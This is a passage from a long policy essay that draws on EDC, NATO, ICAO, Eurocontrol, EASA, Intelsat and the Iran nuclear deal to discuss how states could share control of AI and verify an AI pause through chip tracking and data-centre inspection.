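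Robert Schütze, another legal scholar, replied in Verfassungsblog that the Western European Union had replaced the EDC, so the old ratifications no longer count. He also noted that the EDC treaty was meant to last 50 years and so should have ended by about 2004. Fabbrini and two colleagues answered in *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the signatories never formally abandoned the treaty. They conceded that France would still dislike putting its forces under an American commander, and suggested giving NATO's top post to a French general. Even if they are right about the law, both remaining parliaments would have to agree, and the treaty has already failed in the French parliament once.

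In September 2026 Manfred Weber, who leads the largest group of conservative parties in Europe, also called for a revival of the EDC. He wants joint command structures, drones and satellites so closely linked that nobody could undo the cooperation, according to AostaCronaca's *Weber rispolvera la “Ced”* (2026). That would make it more dependable, but governments may be more reluctant to join something they can't leave.

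### Does a right of recall make sharing acceptable?

NATO's integrated command is much easier to leave than a joint army would be. Governments assign units to its commanders, who plan for them, train them together and can direct them in operations. But the soldiers remain part of their own country's forces, and governments decide which units to provide and when NATO may use them. West Germany assigned all its combat forces this way, while the United States kept many of its forces and ultimate control of its nuclear weapons for itself.

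France used its right to take its forces back. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle told US President Lyndon Johnson that France would stay in NATO but leave its integrated command. French forces left that July, and NATO moved its military headquarters from near Paris to Belgium the following spring. The allies lost bases, supply lines and room to fall back in a war, but the command survived, and France rejoined most of it in 2009. France has spent more than 30 years in the command in total, whereas the European Defence Community (EDC) never commanded any forces.

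A right of recall lets a state take its forces back early, so it loses less if its partner lets it down and needs less confidence in the partner before it shares. But the partner has the same right, which makes its contribution less certain and therefore less valuable to the state.

The planned European army, the European Defence Community (EDC), is the best evidence that such plans failed because states could not recall their forces. French prime minister Pierre Mendès France asked for a way out and was refused. His parliament dropped the treaty, then approved an alternative that left France in charge of its own army. Still, four other countries ratified the EDC without a general right of recall. They were West Germany, which stood to gain its sovereignty, and three small countries that could not have defended themselves alone. A state may not care much about recall if it has little to take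 back.

The UN force is evidence against the claim. France and China wanted a right to use their contingents in self-defence and national emergencies, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union refused to include it. All five would have had something close to that right anyway, because their troops would stay under national command until the Council called them, and each could veto the call. The plan still failed, because the five disagreed about whether their contributions should be equal and about bases.

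The British draft of the Geneva plan also let any state suspend most of the treaty, including the limits on aircraft, if it thought a change of circumstances threatened its security. The state had to notify the others and explain why, but it did not need their permission. This did little to reassure France, which worried about how Germany would use the same right. A state that had secretly prepared to rearm could have suspended the treaty on a date of its choice, while the others would have needed months or years to rebuild their air forces.

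A right of recall therefore seems to help allies facing a common enemy share forces much more than it helps rivals who fear each other. When France left NATO's command, its allies did not expect French troops to attack them. The United States also kept the top command and most of its independent strength, so it never had to trade away its lead, as the Baruch Plan had asked it to do. NATO may be a useful model if the United States and its allies want to pool computing power, but it is a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China, because each would see the other's right of recall as a right to break out.

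The right to withdraw is also worth more for some parts of AI than for others. A country that lends chips to a joint project but keeps them on its own soil can disconnect them in an afternoon, much as France could order its regiments home. But it can't take back a copy of a trained model that it has given its partners. Pooling computing power this way would be closer to NATO's command, while pooling models would be closer to the fused army that the French parliament refused.

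## How did aviation and satellite bodies come to hold shared powers?

Governments that refused to pool their bombers or armies have given shared bodies some control of civil aircraft and satellites, though how much varies widely. The organisation created by the Chicago air conference of 1944 has almost no executive control, while Intelsat, founded in 1964, owned and ran a worldwide satellite network. The powers of two European bodies, one for air traffic control and one for aviation safety, fall between these two.

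### Four plans at Chicago

In November 1944, 54 governments sent delegates to Chicago to agree on how civil aviation should work after the war. The Soviet Union declined to come. The delegates considered four rival plans, according to Sand, Lyon and Pratt in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*. The plans differed mainly in how much power they would give a new international body.

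| Proposed by | What the body would do |
|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | Own and operate international air services, at least on the main routes |
| Canada | License airlines to fly international routes |
| Britain | Fix routes, the number of flights and fares |
| United States | Make technical rules, but only give advice on economic matters |

The United States had a large stock of transport aircraft left over from the war, so open competition suited it. Britain had neglected its airlines during the war and wanted time to catch up. The United States, which had the biggest lead, therefore wanted the weakest aviation body. It now similarly resists shared rules on AI that China says it would welcome.

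The conference rejected the Australian and New Zealand plan early on. The plan had revived an idea from the Geneva disarmament talks of the 1930s. The American and British delegations then argued until they met in secret with the Canadians and worked out a joint text. That text created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which adopts technical standards on matters such as pilots' licences and the airworthiness of aircraft. A government can keep its own rule instead of following a standard, as long as it notifies ICAO.

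The one exception is over the high seas, where ICAO's rules of the air apply to everyone. No state owns that airspace, so none had to give up control of it. Over land, the convention confirmed that each state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty". Thomas, in *International Economic Regulation of Air Transport I*, complained that the conference had not weakened this old principle. No international body could license airlines, prescribe routes, fix fares or stop unfair competition.

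The Chicago delegates had more success in starting their organisation than in giving it power. The convention would take effect once any 26 countries ratified it, so no single state could block it. While governments were ratifying, an interim organisation with the same structure began work in June 1945. The permanent one replaced it in April 1947.

The delegates also put the most disputed subject, the right to fly to other countries and trade there, into two optional agreements. The first let airlines cross a member's territory and land to refuel. The second added the right to carry passengers and freight between members, which the United States had wanted most. Only 16 states signed the second agreement, and the United States withdrew from it in July 1946 when it saw that most countries would not join. At the end of 1960 the convention had 83 members and the first agreement had 55, but the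 second had only 11 and was virtually a "dead letter", as Sand and colleagues put it. Countries instead traded landing rights in pairs, beginning with a deal between Britain and the United States in Bermuda in 1946.

Keeping air rights separate stopped that dispute from wrecking the safety agreement, but it also meant that nothing pushed governments towards a second step. A successful first step need not lead to a larger one, even when nearly every country has taken it. ICAO now has 193 members, but more than 80 years after Chicago it still can't license an airline or set a fare.

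### Eurocontrol and the airspace that France and Britain kept

By the late 1950s airlines were starting to fly jets at about 900 kilometres an hour, fast enough to cross Belgium in about 20 minutes. At each border, one country's controllers had to hand the aircraft over to the next country's. In December 1960 Belgium, Britain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty to control their upper airspace jointly through a new agency, Eurocontrol. If all six had carried it out, the agency would have directed civil aircraft at high altitude from Scotland to the Mediterranean.

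France and Britain backed out of common air traffic control in 1962, before the Eurocontrol treaty took effect in March 1963. They rejected the first plan mainly because their air forces used the same airspace as airliners. A fighter sent to meet an intruder may have to climb through airliners' routes at a few minutes' notice, and both governments wanted their own civil and military controllers to manage this together. Both countries remained members of Eurocontrol, and on paper their national services controlled the upper airspace on its behalf.

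The other four countries went ahead without them. In 1964 they agreed to build a joint control centre at Maastricht in the Netherlands, which opened in 1972. It took over the upper airspace of Belgium and Luxembourg first, then that of northern West Germany a few years later. The Netherlands didn't hand over its own upper airspace until 1986.

The Maastricht centre still controls traffic above 24,500 feet (about 7.5 kilometres) over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. A controller there can tell a pilot over Hanover to climb, turn or slow down without asking a German official. This executive control is very direct, but it covers a small area and a narrow task. West Germany also let Eurocontrol run a centre at Karlsruhe for its southern airspace from 1977, but took it back in the 1980s.

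The members eventually changed the treaty to match what they were doing. A protocol they signed in 1981 took effect in 1986, removing the duty to hand over upper airspace and letting each country choose. Eurocontrol then grew quickly and now has more than 40 members. It collects the fees that airlines pay for crossing the members' airspace. Since the mid-1990s it has also managed traffic flow across the continent, which can mean holding an aircraft on the ground in Athens because French airspace is full.

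Eurocontrol gained members and new tasks after it gave up its most ambitious power. Governments were willing to let it allocate delays because every airline loses if too many aircraft arrive at once, and because allocating delays doesn't stop an air force from using its own country's sky. Few governments copied the Maastricht centre. Eight countries in central and southern Europe agreed in 1997 to build a similar one in Vienna, but never opened it.

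The treaty's history also shows a weakness of legal promises between states. Six governments had accepted a duty to share control, but France and Britain ignored it in practice, and the others had no way to make them comply. The project survived because the other four countries, which were neighbours, could run a useful control centre without them. An AI agreement between allies, by contrast, would not remove the danger from a rival that stayed out.

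### Thirty years of practice before a European safety agency

An airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation authority has certified its design. The authority's engineers check, for example, that the wings can bear the expected loads and that the aircraft can keep flying if an engine fails. If each country did this separately, a manufacturer would have to prove the same things many times under slightly different rules.

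In 1970 several European authorities began writing common codes for large aircraft, partly to help Airbus, which had factories in more than one country. This cooperation grew into the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which later also covered maintenance, airline operations and pilots' licences. The JAA was an association of national regulators with no legal powers of its own. When a company designed a new airliner, a joint team examined it once, and then each country's authority issued its own certificate.

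The JAA system worked fairly well, but members could adopt a common code late or add conditions of their own. Since nobody could compel them, a manufacturer might still face different demands in different countries. In 1991 the European Community, which became part of the EU, began to turn some of the JAA's codes into binding law. National authorities still applied the codes, so there was not yet a shared regulator.

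The EU created the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with a regulation in 2002. EASA took over the certification of aircraft designs in September 2003. Its single certificate replaced the separate national ones, so a member state could no longer approve or reject a new airliner by itself. EU laws extended the agency's work to pilots and airline operations in 2008, and to airports and air traffic control in 2009. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) closed in 2009.

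The earlier joint practice made this transfer a much smaller change. EASA could take over codes that manufacturers already followed, and recruit engineers who had served on joint teams. At first it also paid national authorities to do much of the technical work. After decades of examining aircraft together, French and British officials knew how their foreign colleagues worked, so they had good evidence about whether a shared agency would be competent. But this cooperation lasted 33 years and dealt with a technology that changed slowly. An airliner design often stays in service for decades, while the best AI system may be out of date within months.

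Existing EU law provided the binding force that voluntary practice lacked. The EU created EASA by regulation, the same kind of law it later used for its AI rules, so 15 national parliaments didn't have to ratify a treaty. Governments could adopt the regulation by a qualified majority, so no single country could hold out for concessions. A company that disagrees with EASA's decision on its aircraft can appeal and eventually take the agency to the EU's court. The European Commission can also take a government to court for refusing to recognise a valid certificate.

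Governments also had a practical reason to want common rules. Since the 1990s, an airline licensed in one EU country has been able to fly almost anywhere in the EU, so French passengers might depend on safety checks in Greece or Portugal. EU members had already given up control over which airlines could fly into their countries, and a common safety agency gave them back some influence over how safely those airlines flew.

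EASA's power still has limits. The agency drafts rules, but the Commission adopts the binding ones. National authorities license most pilots and inspect most airlines, and EASA checks how well they do it. A country that finds an urgent danger can act at once, for example by grounding an aircraft type, but it must explain why and withdraw the measure if the EU finds it unjustified. A member can escape the agency's authority only by leaving the EU. Britain left, and its Civil Aviation Authority took back the certification of aircraft designs at the start of 2021.

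### Why the United States shared its satellites

Unlike Chicago and the European agencies, Intelsat involved a leading state giving up its lead. In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a worldwide system alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes a similar organisation for AI.

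The American government chose to share anyway, and it committed itself before consulting its allies. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space, and President Kennedy wanted a success that would impress poorer countries. His administration also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a satellite monopoly that served mainly rich countries. The United States also needed other countries to build or permit ground stations, and it needed their support at the international conference that allocated radio frequencies, where each country had one vote.

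Partners could also help pay. Richard Colino, who later ran Intelsat, told the COMSAT History Project that the international arrangements were "a source of revenue".

The founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reprints it and lists each founding member's quota, which determined its share of the costs and its votes. The United States had 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75% and Japan 2.0%. Of the estimated $200 million cost, the American share was $122 million and the British share $16.8 million. The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private American company that Congress set up in 1962, held the American votes and managed the system.

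The agreement protected American control as more countries joined. Newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%, which was still a majority.

But the United States couldn't make every decision alone. Some important decisions, such as those on budgets, charges and the choice of satellites, needed at least 12.5 percentage points on top of the American vote. France and Britain together had enough, with 14.5. If members were deadlocked for 60 days over certain decisions needed to launch the first satellites, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that many, so with their help the United States could overrule all of Europe. Forethought reports that the United States had insisted on including those three countries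 in the talks as a counterweight to the Europeans.

### Why the other founders accepted the first terms

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, and the United States had a monopoly on suitable rockets. Refusing the American terms would have left Europe without satellites. By joining, it got satellite service, a share of the revenue and free use of inventions from jointly funded contracts. European companies could also win contracts in proportion to their countries' quotas, if their bids were as good as their competitors'.

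Joining also carried little risk. Any member could leave on three months' notice after paying what it owed. The agreement took effect as soon as two governments had approved it, so no country could delay the others, and those that joined had no satellites to give up. By contrast, the first step of the 1946 plan for atomic energy would have required the Soviet Union to give up a great deal.

Europe's main gain in the talks was a promise to renegotiate. Intelsat's committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. Any agreement the conference reached had to let every member contribute to general policy. Both sides expected Europe to be technically stronger by then. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* warned that American bargaining power might be "at its peak during the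 early years", while the country had a monopoly on rockets and communications technology.

The United States therefore accepted less influence later in return for more influence early, when the most important technical choice had to be made. It wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth and can work with simpler ground stations. AT&T had favoured satellites in lower orbits, which would have needed ground stations that poorer countries were less able to afford. Once Intelsat had launched geostationary satellites and its members had built stations to match, they were unlikely to vote to reverse the choice.

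### How the leader gave up its majority

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The promised conference opened that February with 69 members, most of whom wanted an organisation that the United States did not run. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for the last part of the talks, said they took 27 months (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). Australia and Japan, which the United States had brought in to balance Europe, put together the compromise that broke the deadlock.

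The permanent *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) took effect on 12 February 1973, three years later than the founders had planned. It needed approval from two-thirds of the interim members, and those members had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The United States still held more than half of the quotas, so no agreement could take effect without its consent.

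| Date | American share of the votes | What the United States could do |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61.0% | Win ordinary votes alone and block anything |
| Lowest possible under the interim agreement | About 50.6% | The same |
| During the talks of 1969–71 | Over 50% | The same |
| From February 1973 | At most 40% | Block a decision only with three other board members |

The new agreement tied each member's share of ownership to how much it used the system, so the American share would fall automatically as other countries' traffic grew. It also capped any member's votes on the board at 40% and divided the excess equally among the others. For example, if the United States had owned 52% of the system on a board with 24 other members, each of the others would have gained half a percentage point of the vote.

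A substantive decision could pass in two ways. It needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members, however few votes they held. The United States could block the first way with 40% of the votes, but not the second. On a board of 25, 22 members could outvote the United States and two allies, so the United States had to persuade three other members to join it to be sure of a veto.

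Comsat lost management of the system in stages. The agreement gave it a contract for six more years and set deadlines for what had to happen in the meantime.

1. Within one year, the board had to begin studying how Intelsat should manage itself.
2. By the end of 1976, a director general had to take office and supervise Comsat's work.
3. Within four years, the board had to report on a permanent structure, and within five the member governments had to adopt one.
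4. At the end of the sixth year, in February 1979, Comsat's contract ended.

This is the clearest example of a staged transfer among the four cases. Each step had a date, and Comsat had no right to extend its contract if it disliked the new structure. Comsat could also gain from the transfer, because the new management had to contract out technical work as far as practicable, and Comsat was well placed to win some of it.

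The United States could have kept its majority by letting the talks fail, because the interim agreement was to stay in force until a permanent one replaced it. Washburn thought it agreed to the change because Comsat's managers were forward-looking and saw it as inevitable, with 79 members by the end of the talks and more expected. He was sympathetic to Comsat and had bought its stock for his daughter when the company was formed, but his explanation fits the incentives. Members who felt trapped under American control could have left on three months' notice or put their money into a European system, and a global network is worth less to everyone when countries leave it.

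American negotiators also gave up less than it appears from the votes. The hardest dispute was over whether members could set up separate satellite systems. The United States first wanted a single system, but eventually agreed that members could build others if they consulted Intelsat beforehand about any technical or economic harm. Intelsat could only make a recommendation, but Europe still needed American rockets, and Washington's assurances about launching European satellites depended partly on what Intelsat recommended.

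That made a dispute over the agreement's wording important. A letter published by the US State Department describes two readings of the rule that Intelsat's assembly decides by a two-thirds vote. On one reading, the assembly could object to a separate system only if two-thirds of the members voted against it. On the other, which the American delegation shared, the assembly objected unless two-thirds voted in favour. With 79 members voting, an objection would take 53 votes under the first reading but only 27 under the second.

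The United States later launched Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, on the condition that its owners didn't use it commercially. That condition helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. A leading state that shares one part of a technology while keeping control of another can still restrict its partners, but it also gives them a reason to end their dependence.

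### What the four bodies gained

| | Power transferred | Trigger for the next step | Right of exit | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Setting technical standards, which states can decline to follow over their own land | 26 ratifications replaced the interim body; no further step followed | One year's notice | No state lost much |
| Eurocontrol | Control of upper airspace over four states, and later traffic flow across Europe | Each state decided when to hand over its airspace | Members could keep or take back their airspace, as West Germany did at Karlsruhe | Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands |
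| EASA | Certification of aircraft designs, then wider powers over aviation safety | New EU laws, which a majority could pass | Leaving the EU | The large national authorities, especially those of France and Britain |
| Intelsat | Ownership and operation of a satellite system | A date for renegotiation, then a six-year handover of management | Three months' notice, after settling debts | The United States and Comsat |

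Intelsat's members gave it a great deal of power, pooling a whole industry, even though it was one of the easiest of these bodies to leave. They could tolerate partners who might leave because their money was at risk but not their security.

### Which explanation fits the cases?

Shared law among members seems to make a transfer of powers more dependable once governments want it, but it can't make them want it. It helps explain EASA's powers, since EU law and courts turned voluntary standards into binding ones and let the agency's powers grow without a new treaty each time. But five of Eurocontrol's six founders already belonged to the European Economic Community, with its common court, and France still kept control of its airspace. Intelsat held shared powers even though its members had no common court and relied on arbitration to settle disputes.

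Low military stakes explain more, because all four bodies leave armed forces largely alone. The Chicago convention covers civil aircraft, EASA doesn't certify fighters, and Intelsat's permanent agreement did not apply to satellites that members built solely for national security. Eurocontrol is the best test, because civil and military aircraft have to share the same sky. The only founders that refused to hand over their airspace were France and Britain, which were also the only ones that had nuclear weapons or were about to get them.

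Communications satellites had military uses, so the stakes were not always low. According to Forethought, the US Defense Department expected to send all but its classified messages over the civilian network. Intelsat's members shared the inventions that came out of its contracts, but the United States excluded those about rockets and launches because rockets that launched satellites could also carry nuclear warheads. A similar exclusion would be much harder to define for frontier AI, because the same model can help a company write software and help an army attack a power grid.

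The remaining explanation is that leading states share control when it serves them. Stated that loosely, it could explain any case, because a government that shares control can always name some benefit. The cases suggest, more specifically, that a leading state will share control if it needs something from many countries at once and can't easily get it from them one at a time. In aviation, the United States needed landing rights, which it could negotiate country by country, so it had little need for a powerful international body. A worldwide satellite network required many countries to build compatible ground stations and agree on radio frequencies, so the United States had a reason to offer all of them a say.

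Self-interest also explains the timing of the Intelsat bargain, which suited both sides because they expected the American lead to shrink. If the Europeans had expected the lead to grow, a promise to renegotiate in five years would have been worth little to them, and the United States would have had less reason to keep it. The same would be true of a promise from a government that thinks its lead in AI will soon become permanent.

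## How would each state know that the others had done their part?

If a state makes a conditional promise, such as the United States promising to open its data centres once China has opened its own, someone has to declare that the condition has been met. Each government could judge for itself, the governments could decide together through a joint commission, or they could ask a technical agency to certify each step.

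### Who declares a step complete?

Kennedy judged for himself in 1963 whether other states had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the European Union would have judged whether others had done enough to trigger its 30% cut in emissions. A government that judges this for itself never has to act on a finding it disagrees with. But if it loses interest in the deal, it can always claim that the other side's step was incomplete, and the other side can't easily tell whether that is an honest doubt or an excuse.

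A joint commission at least makes the governments argue over the same evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their missile treaties. It could clear up misunderstandings, but it worked by agreement, so it could not find either side at fault without that side's consent. Voting would avoid deadlock but give the decision to whoever held the majority. The Soviet Union distrusted the American plan of 1946 partly for this reason.

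Governments can agree beforehand on which facts a technical agency will certify. This works best with narrow questions. Inspectors can count the machines in a hall, but they can't certify that a state is "behaving responsibly". The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which certifies facts but leaves punishment to governments, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for use with AI.

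### The Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement used all three kinds of judge. The IAEA certified the facts, a joint commission handled disputes, and each government kept the power to declare that another had broken its commitments.

Iran had to act first by cutting its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, reducing its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kg, and filling the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. In October 2015 the American and European governments issued the legal orders that would lift their sanctions, but the orders would take effect only when the IAEA certified these steps. The IAEA did so on 16 January 2016, and the sanctions ended the same day. Iran could therefore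 act first without waiting afterwards for a new political decision in Washington.

The joint commission had eight members, including the EU. If Iran kept inspectors out of a suspicious site, five votes were enough to call for access. Iran, Russia and China had three votes in total, so they could not block a call for access. The procedure could take no more than 24 days.

Certification worked well for the steps it covered. Before the deal, American officials thought Iran could make enough material for one bomb in two to three months. The deal's limits extended that to about a year, and the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them.

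President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. The inspectors' certification could not have met those objections. The United States restored its sanctions and threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, so the European governments that stayed in the deal couldn't deliver most of the trade Iran had been promised. Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, not far from the roughly 90% normally used in bombs.

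The agreement's snapback clause was designed to stop Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran from UN sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. The United States tried to use the clause in 2020, but most of the Council replied that it had given up the right when it left the agreement. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, three weeks before the clause was due to expire.

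By then it was too late to restore the position of 2016. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June, and Iran had suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Iran had also learned to run more advanced centrifuges, and sanctions couldn't take that knowledge away. Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force, which shows that a snapback clause can overcome a veto without making unwilling governments enforce the sanctions.

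### Can the others act in time?

A step is safe only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Inspections of an AI agreement are adequate only if the other states can discover a violation and respond before the violator gains an advantage they can't undo. Suppose inspectors would need three months to discover a violation, and the other states would need two more months to respond, perhaps by restarting their own training runs. They would have seven months to spare if the violator needed twelve months to gain such an advantage, but would be one month too late if it needed only four.

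States can make an unsafe step safer by speeding up inspections, preparing their response in advance or lengthening the breakout time. The Iran agreement lengthened the breakout time by removing centrifuges. But its procedures could also delay a response by about two months, because a complaint could take 35 days to pass through the joint commission and ministers before a 30-day period began at the Security Council.

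Skipping the hearings would be risky, because inspectors make mistakes. If they wrongly accused an honest state at 5% of steps, the chance of at least one false accusation over ten steps would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A clause that cancelled the whole treaty at the first accusation could therefore end it by mistake. Pausing further steps while experts examined the evidence would do less damage.

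Detection also depends partly on chance. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-four chance of spotting the breach each month. If the breakout time is twelve months and the response time is two, they have ten months to find it, which gives them a 1 − 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or 94%, chance of success. If the breakout time is four months, they have only two months, and the chance falls to 44%. In the earlier example of cheating on a pledge for a large prize, inspectors had to catch eight cheats in nine, or 89%, so only the longer breakout time would be enough.

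AI makes the calculation harder because breakout time may shrink even while every state keeps the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during a pause in AI development, so the longer the pause has lasted, the sooner a state that secretly resumed work would catch up with the most advanced AI. Suppose a breakout would take twelve months at the start of a pause, and the compute available for it doubles every year. If the work needed stays the same, breakout time falls to six months after one year and three months after two. If detection and response take five months, the safety margin would be gone after about 15 months.

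How much time inspectors have also depends on how close states are to dangerous capabilities when they pause. According to *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, so the last stretch towards those capabilities would take less time than the one before. A later pause would therefore leave inspectors less time, and states that wait for clearer evidence of danger may pause too late for inspections to protect them.

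### What inspectors could check

Verification methods range from counting chips to working out what those chips computed. The ratings below draw on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), and newer work.

| What to check | Usable now? |
|---|---|
| Production of new chips | Yes, if the factories and their governments cooperate |
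| Location of chips | Partly; better checks on exported chips could be ready in about a year |
| Size and power use of data centres | Yes for large ones, but much less reliable for small or hidden ones |
| Declared training runs | Partly; people can check records now, but dependable measuring devices need research |
| What a run computed | No; it needs research and probably several years of work |

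Chip production is the best place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that chipmakers are few enough for inspectors to follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. As a last resort, governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically feasible today, but they don't assess the legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China's own chip factories would have to admit inspectors too.

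Chips that companies have already sold are considerably harder to track than new ones, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that governments could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

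Export controls may give governments practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks that governments could introduce in about a year on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. These checks might later help to monitor an international agreement. The US Chip Security Act, a bill to prevent the diversion of chips to China, was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

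Outsiders may be able to tell which chips a model was trained on without access to the hardware. In November 2026 a research group led by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, reported that six Chinese models contained numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not sell to China without a licence. The group tested its method on 24 other models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. But the traces come from the start of training, and they don't reveal who owned the chips or where they were. The companies could have rented them abroad. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* explains that the findings don't prove smuggling or a breach of export controls, and that nobody outside the group has fully repeated the tests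 on physical chips. Under a treaty, states could reasonably request an inspection based on evidence like this, but it would be a poor reason to trigger snapback.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find by satellite, without anyone's permission, because they need a great deal of cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable down to about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. That figure rests on one study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres. Electricity records are of limited help because factories and cryptocurrency mines also use large, steady amounts of power.

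A frontier training run is well above this limit. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus (*There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*) that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A state that wanted to advance the frontier in secret would have to explain why a very large data center had been running for months.

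### What were the chips doing?

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Companies can declare their training runs today, but someone has to check the declarations.

People could do some of this work without new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, and staff interviews as simple and well tried, but it is unclear how well either would work against a determined government. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of chip use through monitoring systems the companies already run. This access could reveal even fairly subtle breaches, but it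 would also give each country's inspectors an unusually close view of the other's most valuable industry.

Technical checks could be less intrusive. Chips might keep a secure log of their work, or separate devices might record the chips' power use or the data passing between them. Inspectors could then rerun part of a declared training run and check whether the results and the total computing time matched. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds plausible ways to build all of these, but warns that states could probably get around them until researchers have made substantial progress.

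Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that states couldn't reliably verify rules about data-centre computations today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that algorithms improve quickly and that companies can train large models across many small sites. Their scheme would need special verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and trusted to process the evidence.

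A jointly owned laboratory might be easier to check than a promise to limit national laboratories. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool AI resources as verifiable now, because the members of a shared institution can see how it uses what they gave it. But each member would still want to know that the others hadn't kept a better laboratory at home, so the problem of hidden sites would remain.

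Newer studies broadly confirm that progress is uneven. *Beyond Training* (2026) considers inference, the running of a model after training. Some chips can already produce secure evidence about the software they run, and cloud companies mainly need to make this evidence available to customers. But certificates showing what computation produced each answer still need research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that cloud companies already widely check their customers' identities, but that chips designed to prevent anyone from linking them into large clusters don't yet exist. New hardware takes years to design, and replacing existing hardware takes even longer.

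AI can change a lot in five years, so a treaty that waited for the best verification tools might begin too late. Governments could start researching these tools before they agree on any limits, since the research would not commit them to anything. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop verification methods together.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" on training frontier models. The pause would rely mainly on the checks that are closest to ready. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which would run approved models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Some could have a particular model built into their circuits.

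Inspectors would then spend less effort finding out what new chips were doing, because the chips' design would make that clear. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper article by three of the report's authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, says such a pause could last a decade or more. People would keep the benefits of existing AI in the meantime. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other is pausing too.

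The millions of existing chips are a harder problem. In the English version of the article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail without a complete enough census of them. Their plan would phase out the old chips as new ones became available. Until then, inspectors would have to check how companies used the old chips, and the methods for doing that are the least developed. Fithian told Nautilus that the tools were still being developed and would take time to become reliable. He still thinks the task is manageable because frontier training happens on such a large scale.

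The phase-out would also have to keep up with better algorithms. Suppose companies retired a fifth of the remaining old chips each year, while the number of chips needed to train a given model halved every year. After five years only a third of the old chips would be left, but each could do 32 times as much useful training, so together they could do about ten times as much as the original stock could at the start. To prevent any increase, companies would have to retire half of the remaining chips every year. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the pause would depend on how fast training became more efficient.

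The plan would probably be easier to verify than a cap on training runs, but harder for chipmakers and the leading AI companies to accept. Its authors acknowledge that it would also make some developers of existing models privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. They suggest that a few internationally governed research sites could keep training-capable chips for declared, open work.

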